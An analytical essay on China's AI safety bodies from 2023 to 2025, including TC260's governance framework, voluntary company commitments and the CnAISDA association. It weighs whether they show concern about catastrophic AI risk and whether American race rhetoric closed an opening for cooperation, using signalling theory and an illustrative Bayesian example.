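# China's AI safety institutions, 2023–2025: did they show a partner worried about catastrophic risk?

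## China's AI safety bodies and documents, 2023–2025

Between September 2024 and February 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework of AI risks and ways to manage them, seventeen companies signed a list of safety commitments, and then eight universities, laboratories and think tanks founded an association. They founded it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023.

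Did these institutions show that China's government shared the fear, voiced by a number of leading AI researchers, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe? And did American officials leave that fear unanswered by describing AI as a race the United States had to win against China? The second question matters only if the answer to the first is at least partly yes. If Chinese leaders were worried about catastrophe, there was an opening for agreements on dangerous AI, and American officials' language may have helped to close it.

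### The terms of the dispute

Chinese documents on AI safety are hard to interpret partly because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that it is the second half of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, cyberattacks, political content or all three, and readers of the English version see only the translator's choice of word.

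*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a standard for chatbots and image generators from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's own English title used "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they judged that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. A reader who knows "AI safety" as the study of dangerous machines would expect a text about weapons or runaway systems, but most of the standard is about something else. An appendix lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and the later groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of individual rights and unreliable answers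 in fields such as medicine.

The tests in the standard follow the same list. A provider should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, and its model must decline at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer. Only one sentence covers the dangers that a Western safety researcher would look for. In it, TC260 tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The standard therefore covers both senses of *anquan*, but very unequally, and neither English title reflects this imbalance.

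Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, chiefly from AI-assisted weapons or attacks, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give attacks on critical infrastructure as one example and say that specialists often link such risks to the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. A government can worry a good deal about AI, and regulate it, because of fraud, unemployment or political dissent without worrying about catastrophic risk.

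An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for serious risks. The first two date from the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, and the US Department of Commerce (2023) assigned it to develop standards and provide test environments. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and planned to test, among other things, whether language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Later institutes varied a good deal. Canada, France and India divided the work among existing organisations, and Singer and colleagues note that neither France nor India mentioned, when announcing its institute, that advanced AI might be hard to control. Having an AI safety institute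 therefore doesn't by itself show that a government is worried about catastrophe, in China or elsewhere.

Race rhetoric means public statements that present AI as a contest the United States must win against China. It often accompanied American governments' measures against Chinese technology, but is separate from them. One such measure is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not freely export. In January 2025 officials added eleven Chinese organisations to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributes ten of the additions to AI research that advanced China's military modernisation. The Federal Register notice (2025) lists the AI developer Zhipu among the additions.

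### Who answers to whom

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state. Its most senior body is the Politburo Standing Committee, whose seven members include the party leader, Xi Jinping; the full Politburo has 24. The wider Central Committee meets in plenary sessions, and its Third Plenum, in July 2024, set domestic policy for the following years. The Central Committee adopted the plenum's resolution on 18 July, and Xinhua published the *Full text* (2024) three days later. One clause, in a passage on public security that also covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, calls for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the official English version uses "safety" here, where translators of some earlier documents had used "security". Bloomberg (2024) rendered the same clause as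 a plan for an "AI security supervision system". Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that both convenes and chronicles discussions of AI safety in China, so it has a stake in the subject.

Below the party leadership, the State Council, the government's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, directs the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) belongs to both hierarchies. It is the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, and the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) calls it the country's "central Internet regulator and censor". Under rules from July 2023, a developer must register a public chatbot or image generator with the cyberspace authorities, submit a safety assessment based on TC260's requirements, and let officials try the model before release. Concordia AI counted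 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

TC260 formally answers to the Standardization Administration, but in practice the CAC steers it. The Standardization Administration manages national standards under the authority of the State Council, according to *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* records that a CAC vice-minister presided over a new committee's first meeting some years ago. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes TC260 as the CAC's means of keeping its influence over AI policy.

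The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which writes policy reports and evaluates AI models. CAICT works closely with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies guided by the ministry. MIIT is responsible for developing industry and the CAC for policing information, but their responsibilities overlap. In 2024 they issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* jointly with the Standardization Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. In December 2024 MIIT set up an AI standards committee with a working group on safety and governance, although TC260 was already drafting standards on the same subject.

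Universities and state-backed laboratories have no regulatory power but influence policy through advice. They include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to officials, and university presidents are generally party officials themselves. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for instance, advises the State Council. Two city governments set up AI safety bodies in 2024, Shanghai in July and Beijing in September, but neither body joined the national association formed in 2025.

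### The three institutions

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. On 9 September 2024, TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or Framework 1.0, as a guide for governments, companies and researchers, not a formal standard. The committee wrote it to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text that PYMNTS, an American business news site, dates to 18 October 2023. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" instead of "safety" in its English report, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The CAC announced a revised version, Framework 2.0, on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

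The AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that 17 Chinese companies endorsed through the AIIA on 24 December 2024, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu also signed the nearest foreign equivalent, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

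The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, and it presents itself abroad as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support but did not name a department.

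### Chinese and American moves in order

Two of the three Chinese institutions date from Joe Biden's presidency and the third from the first month of Donald Trump's second term. A speech by the Trump administration cannot have discouraged steps that Chinese bodies had already taken, though it may have affected what they did next. American policy under Biden was mixed. The US Department of Commerce (2024) took the lead in implementing his executive order on AI and launched an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit, as its *AI Safety Institute* page records. It also tightened its restrictions on chips. A January 2025 notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in charge of export controls, refers to both the controls of 2 December 2024 and the newer AI Diffusion rule. China continued to issue diplomatic texts through 2025, including the plan that a Shanghai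 conference released in July, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Among the moves on each side were the following. Where the two governments acted together, both columns have an entry.

| Date | Chinese moves | American moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Academics and business leaders sign a statement on extinction risk from AI | A private nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, publishes the statement | Singer and colleagues |
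| July 2023 | Government issues interim rules for generative AI services | | Concordia AI |
| 18 October 2023 | Government issues the Global AI Governance Initiative | | PYMNTS |
| October 2023 | | Biden signs an executive order on AI | US Department of Commerce |
| 1 November 2023 | | Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute | Infosecurity Magazine |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | United States signs the Bletchley Declaration | Singer and colleagues |
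| November 2023 | Xi announces government talks on AI with Biden | Biden announces the talks with Xi | Concordia AI |
| January 2024 | Li Qiang calls human control of AI a red line | | Concordia AI |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 issues its requirements for generative AI | | TC260 |
| March 2024 | China co-sponsors the American UN resolution | United States introduces a UN resolution on trustworthy AI | Concordia AI |
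| May 2024 | Officials attend the first government talks | Officials attend the first government talks | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments | | DigiChina |
| May 2024 | | Commerce secretary launches the network of institutes | US Department of Commerce |
| 5 June 2024 | MIIT, the CAC and two other bodies issue guidelines for AI standards | | MIIT |
| July 2024 | China introduces a UN resolution on AI capacity-building | United States co-sponsors the Chinese resolution | Concordia AI |
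| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum adopts its resolution, with the clause on AI oversight | | Xinhua |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260 issues Framework 1.0 | | Xinhua |
| November 2024 | China agrees to keep nuclear weapons under human control | United States agrees to the same | Concordia AI |
| November 2024 | | United States hosts the network's first meeting; China is not a member | DigiChina |
| 2 December 2024 | | Commerce Department issues new chip export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security |
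| 24 December 2024 | 17 companies endorse the AI Safety Commitments | | Concordia AI |
| January 2025 | TC260 publishes a draft list of AI safety standards | | Concordia AI |
| 15 January 2025 | | Commerce Department adds 11 Chinese organisations to the Entity List | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 20 January 2025 | | Trump rescinds Biden's executive order | Singer and colleagues |
| 21 January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos against disorderly AI competition | | Concordia AI |
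| 10–11 February 2025 | China signs the Paris summit statement | United States declines to sign | Concordia AI |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Vice-President JD Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris | Singer and colleagues |
| 25 February 2025 | Revised national emergency plan lists AI among risks to monitor | | Concordia AI |
| 28 February 2025 | Politburo session places AI risks under public security | | Concordia AI |
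| April 2025 | Politburo holds a study session on AI | | Singer and colleagues |
| By June 2025 | | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List | Singer and colleagues |
| June 2025 | | Commerce Department renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Singer and colleagues |
| 26 July 2025 | Shanghai conference releases a global AI governance action plan | | Xinhua |
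| 15 September 2025 | CAC announces Framework 2.0 | | SESEC |

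## Three readings of the Chinese record, and how to test them

All sides agree that the three institutions exist and that Chinese experts and officials have spoken of catastrophic risk. They disagree about motive. Some writers think China's government shared the fear and Washington ignored it. Others think Beijing wanted standing abroad and control at home. A third group credits a circle of worried experts who won an official platform but little power over policy.

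### A missed partner

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion article published in TIME in August 2025, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive Brian Tse argued against a view he found common in American policy and technology circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety, so the United States needn't either (Tse 2025). He cited a Politburo study session, chaired by Xi, that warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that placed AI safety next to pandemics and cyberattacks. He also wrote that regulators required safety assessments for generative AI and had recently taken more than 3,500 non-compliant products off the market. China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together, and the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year.

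Yet the two governments had met to discuss AI risk only once, in May 2024. That September, officials on both sides hinted at a second round, but it never took place under Biden, and Tse doubted that Trump would revive it. He called this "a missed opportunity". On his account, the failure began before Trump took office.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, examines the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He concludes that this idea "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke gave a fuller account in The Wire China after the Shanghai conference of July 2025. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers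 doubt that the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work. The top leaders, they add, have not made AGI a national target, and the state has focused on spreading AI through the economy, with no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They also see "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks", which they say the United States was "shutting down". Their examples include the decision to leave Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and the listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List.

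Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds evidence on how China was using its resources. The government's AI+ plan for the economy does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it once, cautiously, as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it extends his case but does not independently confirm it.

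Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Between 2023 and 2025 Chinese officials came to regard catastrophic AI risk as a serious problem.
2. They wanted to work on it with the United States.
3. China was not racing to AGI, so the United States could have accepted without handing a rival the lead.
4. American officials and companies described a race anyway, and this kept their government from accepting.

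If all four are true, the United States lost a chance to reduce a danger that both governments recognised.

Chinese participants argue along similar lines. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, which the South China Morning Post edited from her speech in Paris, Fu (2025) wrote that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms" just when AI most demanded them. According to Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), she also warned in Paris that AI could beat humankind if countries faced it separately, and complained of American efforts to "blockade" China. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports her argument that American companies lead in frontier research and Chinese ones in putting AI to work in industry, so the safest path would combine the two, and whatever keeps them apart is itself a safety problem. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China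 Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, who writes from the Tsinghua centre that published Fu's article, complains that people abroad overlook China's openness to dialogue on AI safety.

The most recent compilation of this kind is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. It opens with Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". It also cites a third edition of TC260's framework, from September 2026, whose drafters ask whether self-improving AI may outpace human control. Twelve of the memo's thirteen entries concern statements, signatures or published texts, and the other concerns the founding of CnAISDA.

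Several of these premises are open to doubt. Tse's list mixes the meanings of *anquan*. He does not say which rules the 3,500 withdrawn products had broken, and China's rules for chatbots deal mostly with content. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's best evidence that China was not racing also weakens the claim that its leaders were afraid, because an adviser who thinks AGI is far off has less reason to worry about losing control of it. Both claims can be true, since AI could help someone build a weapon well before it reached human level, and a government may prepare for distant dangers. But the claim about fear then needs evidence of its own. Competitive language also came from China as well as the United States. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi urging his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, although it distinguishes this from talk of winning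 or losing a war.

### Diplomacy and domestic control

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that China was courting an AI disaster. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) opens with Chernobyl. While the superpowers watched each other's arsenals, the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor, a series of operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". The comparison suggests judging a government by how it handles technical failure rather than by what its officials say about safety. It also gives a reason to deny China advanced technology. According to the subtitle of a newsletter's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, restrictions on Chinese chips "may reduce the probability of an AI disaster".

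CNAS posted the article on 30 May 2023, more than a year before the first of the three Chinese institutions appeared. Drexel and Kelley therefore give a reason to start out sceptical but do not explain what Chinese bodies did next.

Later writers ask what Beijing stood to gain. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist, an Australian defence-policy publication, calls Xi's appeal for openness "somewhat self-serving". It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. Alexander Evans, a former British official, makes the related point that no country controls the whole supply chain, so China has to cooperate with others. In the same speech Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials commonly direct at American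 export controls. On this account, when China appeals for shared safety it is also seeking access to chips.

The domestic half of the case rests on the rules that China enforces. Sheehan and Singer, who do not dismiss Chinese safety work, write that the country's binding AI regulations have been driven mainly by control of politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. The government writes binding rules about speech but only voluntary guidance about weapons, which shows that it cares more about speech. Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes a general Chinese view that AI is manageable and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It contrasts this with the alarm in the United States after AI systems hacked into computer networks.

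American officials have drawn the practical conclusion that other countries should not set the rules for AI. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, as Transformer reports. At the UN Security Council in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta, went further and described Senator Bernie Sanders's public discussion with two Chinese scientists as a gift to Chinese propaganda. His group has used the Chinese threat to argue against regulating AI companies, so self-interest affects this side as it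 affects Concordia AI on the other.

The argument for this position is that Beijing's ordinary motives explain everything it did. It published a framework, encouraged company pledges and sent a delegation to Paris because it wanted influence over international rules, relief from export controls and obedient chatbots. There is then no need to suppose that its leaders also feared catastrophe. If that is right, an American government that slowed its own companies in exchange for Chinese assurances would have made a real concession and received only words.

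A government can want chips and fear runaway AI at the same time, so explaining the record without fear does not show that fear was absent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* attributes China's cooperative language to both genuine ideology and diplomatic strategy. A concern with domestic control does not rule out fear of runaway AI either, because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, a system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A ruling party preoccupied with its own authority might take that danger more seriously than other governments do, though for reasons that have little to do with humanity.

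Diplomacy and domestic control also predict different things. If officials mainly wanted to impress foreigners, their documents should appear in English and at international meetings but change little at home. If they mainly wanted control, the documents should be aimed at Chinese companies and lead to rules that regulators enforce. A sceptic who switches between these motives to fit the evidence can explain any document.

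### A concerned minority with a platform

Singer and colleagues based their view of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and a review of hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace the concern about catastrophe to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It reached policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that produced them. The scientists kept speaking out, at home as well as abroad. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

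After Bletchley these experts wanted an institute of their own. Singer and colleagues call them "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until those with power take it up. Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed the institute mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth. The result suited both parties because the experts gained a national platform and the government took on no binding duty to test its companies' models.

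On this reading, the concern was sincere and the institution was real, but the institution is evidence only about the people who built it. American officials who approached CnAISDA would have found serious counterparts who shared much of the Western researchers' fear but could not have committed China to anything. Singer and colleagues describe these counterparts' view as a minority position within Chinese AI policy. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter AI Frontiers article based on the same research, the same three writers ask whether CnAISDA is "mostly talk" and answer that it has so far taken little substantive action on risks that could spread worldwide.

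This conclusion could change. Singer and colleagues thought the Politburo's April 2025 session might show the experts' ideas reaching the leadership. Six months later, Sheehan and Singer still found that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They added that Beijing's growing attention to technical countermeasures might be giving substance to what had been symbolic talk.

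The minority account is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. Inaction on catastrophic risk can be explained by the minority's weakness, and action by its success. To be testable, the account has to predict an order of events, with expert alarm first, then official language, then binding measures, starting with those that cost industry least. It also depends on distinguishing experts from government, which is hard to do in China. The same description would fit many countries, and Singer and colleagues remark that the will to deal with catastrophic risk may be limited in China "as elsewhere". A reader who requires the whole Chinese state to be afraid before counting China as a partner should apply the same standard to the United States.

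### Cheap talk and costly signals

Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 shows why the dispute is hard to settle from texts. He called reckless competition over AI a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI noted that no Chinese official had applied the phrase to international AI competition before, and took it as a sign of heightened concern. It also acknowledged that his remarks fitted China's usual criticism of American export controls. Listeners could therefore interpret the speech as a warning or as a complaint about chips, depending on what they already believed.

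Political scientists have long studied this problem because governments have always had reasons to misrepresent their intentions. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished between "signals" and "indices". A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a state's claim to be strong, gets its meaning by agreement, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An index, such as a state's victory in battle, carries some evidence of its own because observers believe the sender could not easily fake it.

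Economists and political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it without giving anything up. Such statements can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. Drivers who announce which side of the road they will take, for example, have no reason to lie. Cheap talk becomes unreliable when the speaker would gain from being believed even if the statement were false. A government could win access to chips or slow a rival by professing concern about AI, and an American company could avoid regulation by professing alarm about China.

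A costly signal is an act that a sender without the stated intention would be unlikely to take. James Fearon's article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing at first but will suffer if he breaks his word, for instance because he has made a public promise that voters or allies will punish him for abandoning. A leader who sinks costs spends resources up front that he cannot recover, as when he sends troops to a frontier. In AI policy, a law that fines companies for releasing untested models, or a treaty with inspectors, would tie a government's hands. A large state laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities would be a sunk cost.

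How much a promise binds a leader depends on who could punish them for breaking it. Chinese leaders face no opposition party or independent press, so public pressure holds them to their statements less than it would an elected leader. Within the party-state, though, a phrase from Xi can change what lower-level officials do, and they may suffer if they ignore it. The audience for a statement therefore matters as well as its wording.

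Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies the same logic to trust. It considers two states that would both prefer to cooperate but cannot rule out that the other means to exploit them. One can reassure the other with a gesture that would be too damaging for a would-be exploiter to make but is small enough for an honest state to risk. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men, without waiting for the West to make equal cuts. A Soviet leader who planned to attack would have wanted to keep those men. A comparable gesture in AI would be for a government to hold back a powerful model even though its rivals might release theirs.

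Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this work to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs are ones the sender commits to keep bearing, such as regular inspections. Reducible costs are ones the sender bears at the outset but may later recover, depending on what it does. One of their examples is Anthropic, an American AI developer, which held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, and so gave up the advantage of going first.

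A costly government action is good evidence of a particular concern only if other concerns would not have justified the same cost. Withdrawing 3,500 AI products from the market costs a government something, and it is good evidence that regulators care about compliance with their rules, but it is weak evidence that they fear catastrophe if they would have withdrawn the same products over political content, fraud or missing paperwork. Much of China's AI regulation raises this problem, because it costs companies money but may be motivated by something other than catastrophic risk.

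A risky act is also evidence about the person who takes the risk. Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Chinese scientists joined Western ones in a public statement on AI risk. Drexel told TIME that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands, which would make the signatures a sign of sincerity. He also suspected that the scientists had cleared the statement with officials first. Henshall and Gordon (2023) pointed out in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that official approval could mean that officials were concerned too. But approval would also have made signing safer. The more the state had endorsed the statement, the less the signatures show about the scientists, though they may show more about the state.

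### A worked example, with invented figures

Probabilities make it easier to see the difference between a document and an act that requires sacrifice. The figures here are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates about China.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain government is seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and the government then publishes a non-binding document on the subject. Suppose also that 90 per cent of concerned governments would publish such a document, and that 70 per cent of unconcerned ones would too, to look responsible or to gain a seat in negotiations. Out of 1,000 such governments, 270 of the 300 concerned ones and 490 of the 700 unconcerned ones would publish. Of the 760 that publish, 270 are concerned, so the document raises the observer's estimate from 30 to about 36 per cent.

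Suppose instead that the government delays a leading national company's release of a powerful model until the company has tested it for dangerous abilities. Only 30 per cent of concerned governments would do this, and 3 per cent of unconcerned ones. That gives 90 concerned governments and 21 unconcerned ones, so the chance that this one is concerned rises to 90 in 111, or about 81 per cent.

The rule behind both results is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to use with odds:

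odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if concerned ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

The starting odds that the government is concerned are 3 to 7. The document multiplies them by 90/70, about 1.3, and the delay multiplies them by 30/3, which is 10. Each multiplier is how much likelier a concerned government is than an unconcerned one to do the same thing. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of concern, even though a concerned government is much likelier to publish a document than to delay a model.

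An observer's starting estimate also matters. Someone persuaded by Drexel and Kelley might begin at 10 per cent, and someone persuaded by Tse at 60.

| Starting belief that the government is concerned | After a non-binding document | After a delayed release | If no delay occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 53% | 7% |
| 30% | 36% | 81% | 24% |
| 60% | 66% | 94% | 52% |

Sceptics and optimists disagree about as much after a new Chinese document as they did before it, which helps explain why each new text has produced two sets of commentary and changed few minds. After a delay, both would think concern about catastrophic risk more likely than not.

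Publishing nothing would have been stronger evidence against concern than the absence of a delay is. If the government had published nothing, the observer who began at 30 per cent should have dropped to about 12.5 per cent, because a concerned government would be very unlikely to stay silent. The fact that it did publish proves little. The absence of a delay lowers the estimate only to 24 per cent, since most concerned governments would not order one. Secrecy weakens this evidence further. If outsiders learn of only one delay in three, hearing of none lowers the estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent.

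Repeated documents are easy to overcount because they are seldom independent evidence. Treating five non-binding texts as independent, each with the same 90 and 70 per cent chances, would raise the estimate from 30 to 60 per cent. But a government that has decided to present itself as responsible will publish the second, third and fourth whether it is concerned or not, so the later texts add almost nothing. MIRI's thirteen entries have this weakness, though a text from a new author or on a new danger adds more than a repetition does.

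The 3 per cent figure matters most in the example. If unconcerned governments often delayed models for other reasons, such as checks on political content, their chance of a delay might be 20 per cent instead. A delay would then raise the estimate to only 39 per cent, about as much as the document does. An observer of China therefore has to find out why a release was late before counting it as evidence of concern.

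### Where the readings part

The first disputed point is whether the documents bind anyone. TC260's framework is guidance and the company commitments are voluntary, so on their own they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. But Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese regulators to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than Americans would turn their own guidance into law. The test is which parts have become mandatory. A required label on AI-generated images would support the view that Beijing cares about content. If Beijing instead made companies test whether their models help with biological weapons, and penalized those that didn't, that would be hard to explain as diplomacy.

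The next test is conduct. AI Frontiers names the companies' compliance with their own commitments as a key indicator, and says that a bigger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of the leadership's concern. The same article calls compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy around the world, so Chinese companies have to be compared with companies elsewhere. If a Chinese company publishes no risk plan while most of its American rivals publish theirs, that is evidence of a difference, but it is weaker evidence about China in particular if few companies anywhere do what they promised.

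The readings also differ on who in China was concerned. "China" can mean Yao, the staff of a standards committee, the CAC or the Standing Committee of the Politburo, and an act by one is uncertain evidence about the others. Tse's case depends on concern near the top. Singer and colleagues' case depends only on concern among the experts and some sign that the leadership did not yet share it. Sceptics like Drexel and Kelley can accept that the experts are sincere, because their doubt is about the state. The most useful evidence is what leaders did when safety and growth conflicted, because they could praise both in speeches without having to choose between them.

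The last disagreement, over whether American words made the difference, assumes that there was an opening to close. There might have been one even if the Chinese leadership was never much afraid of catastrophe, in which case Washington might have missed a useful counterpart. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the decisive choices to be domestic and made from national self-interest, but still sees value in talks through which each country learns what the other does about safety. A column in Jewish World Review similarly calls for enough visibility into each other's fears to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness, and says that this would not require trusting Beijing.

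To show that race rhetoric closed the opening, one would need evidence that Chinese officials were ready to act, that they drew back after particular American statements, and that they did so because of those statements and not the chip controls. Most of the obstacles that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list are actions, such as export controls, the Entity List, and exclusion from the network of institutes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise blames competition in general for delaying an international framework, a broader claim that is easier to defend. American policy also did not always match the rhetoric. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that Washington allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race above all else would hardly have done. It also warns that the race narrative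 could still become self-fulfilling if it persuades Chinese leaders that they have to race.

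## The national AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, which issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, worked under the guidance of the CAC, so it was closer to power over companies than the other two Chinese institutions. If officials were going to turn concern about catastrophic risk into duties for developers, they were most likely to start with the Framework.

### Who wrote it

In an announcement translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC credits CNCERT/CC, the state centre that coordinates China's response to cyberattacks, with bringing together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories, universities and the technical organisations closest to government. TC260 had also consulted widely on Framework 1.0, and Geopolitechs thinks it did so to make the result practical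 and acceptable to industry.

A passage on runaway AI in such a document had to satisfy a regulator, state engineers and companies that might one day have to comply with it, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists generally accepted than a speech by one worried scientist. But agreeing to it committed the companies to little, because the CAC classed Framework 2.0 as a technical document and a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

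### How the Framework is built

TC260's English text of Framework 1.0 covers principles, risks, remedies and practical advice, in that order. Two adjacent principles are to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and to treat preventing risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 gave no rule for cases where they conflict, such as when a powerful model is ready for sale before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

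The taxonomy has 26 risks. Half are "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, such as outputs that nobody can explain, biased training data and hidden backdoors. The other half come from the use of AI, and TC260 sorted them into cyberspace, the real world, "cognitive" matters such as propaganda, and ethics. The range reflects the breadth of the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". One inherent risk is that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. By including it, TC260 in effect classified American chip controls as an AI safety problem, though it did not name the United States.

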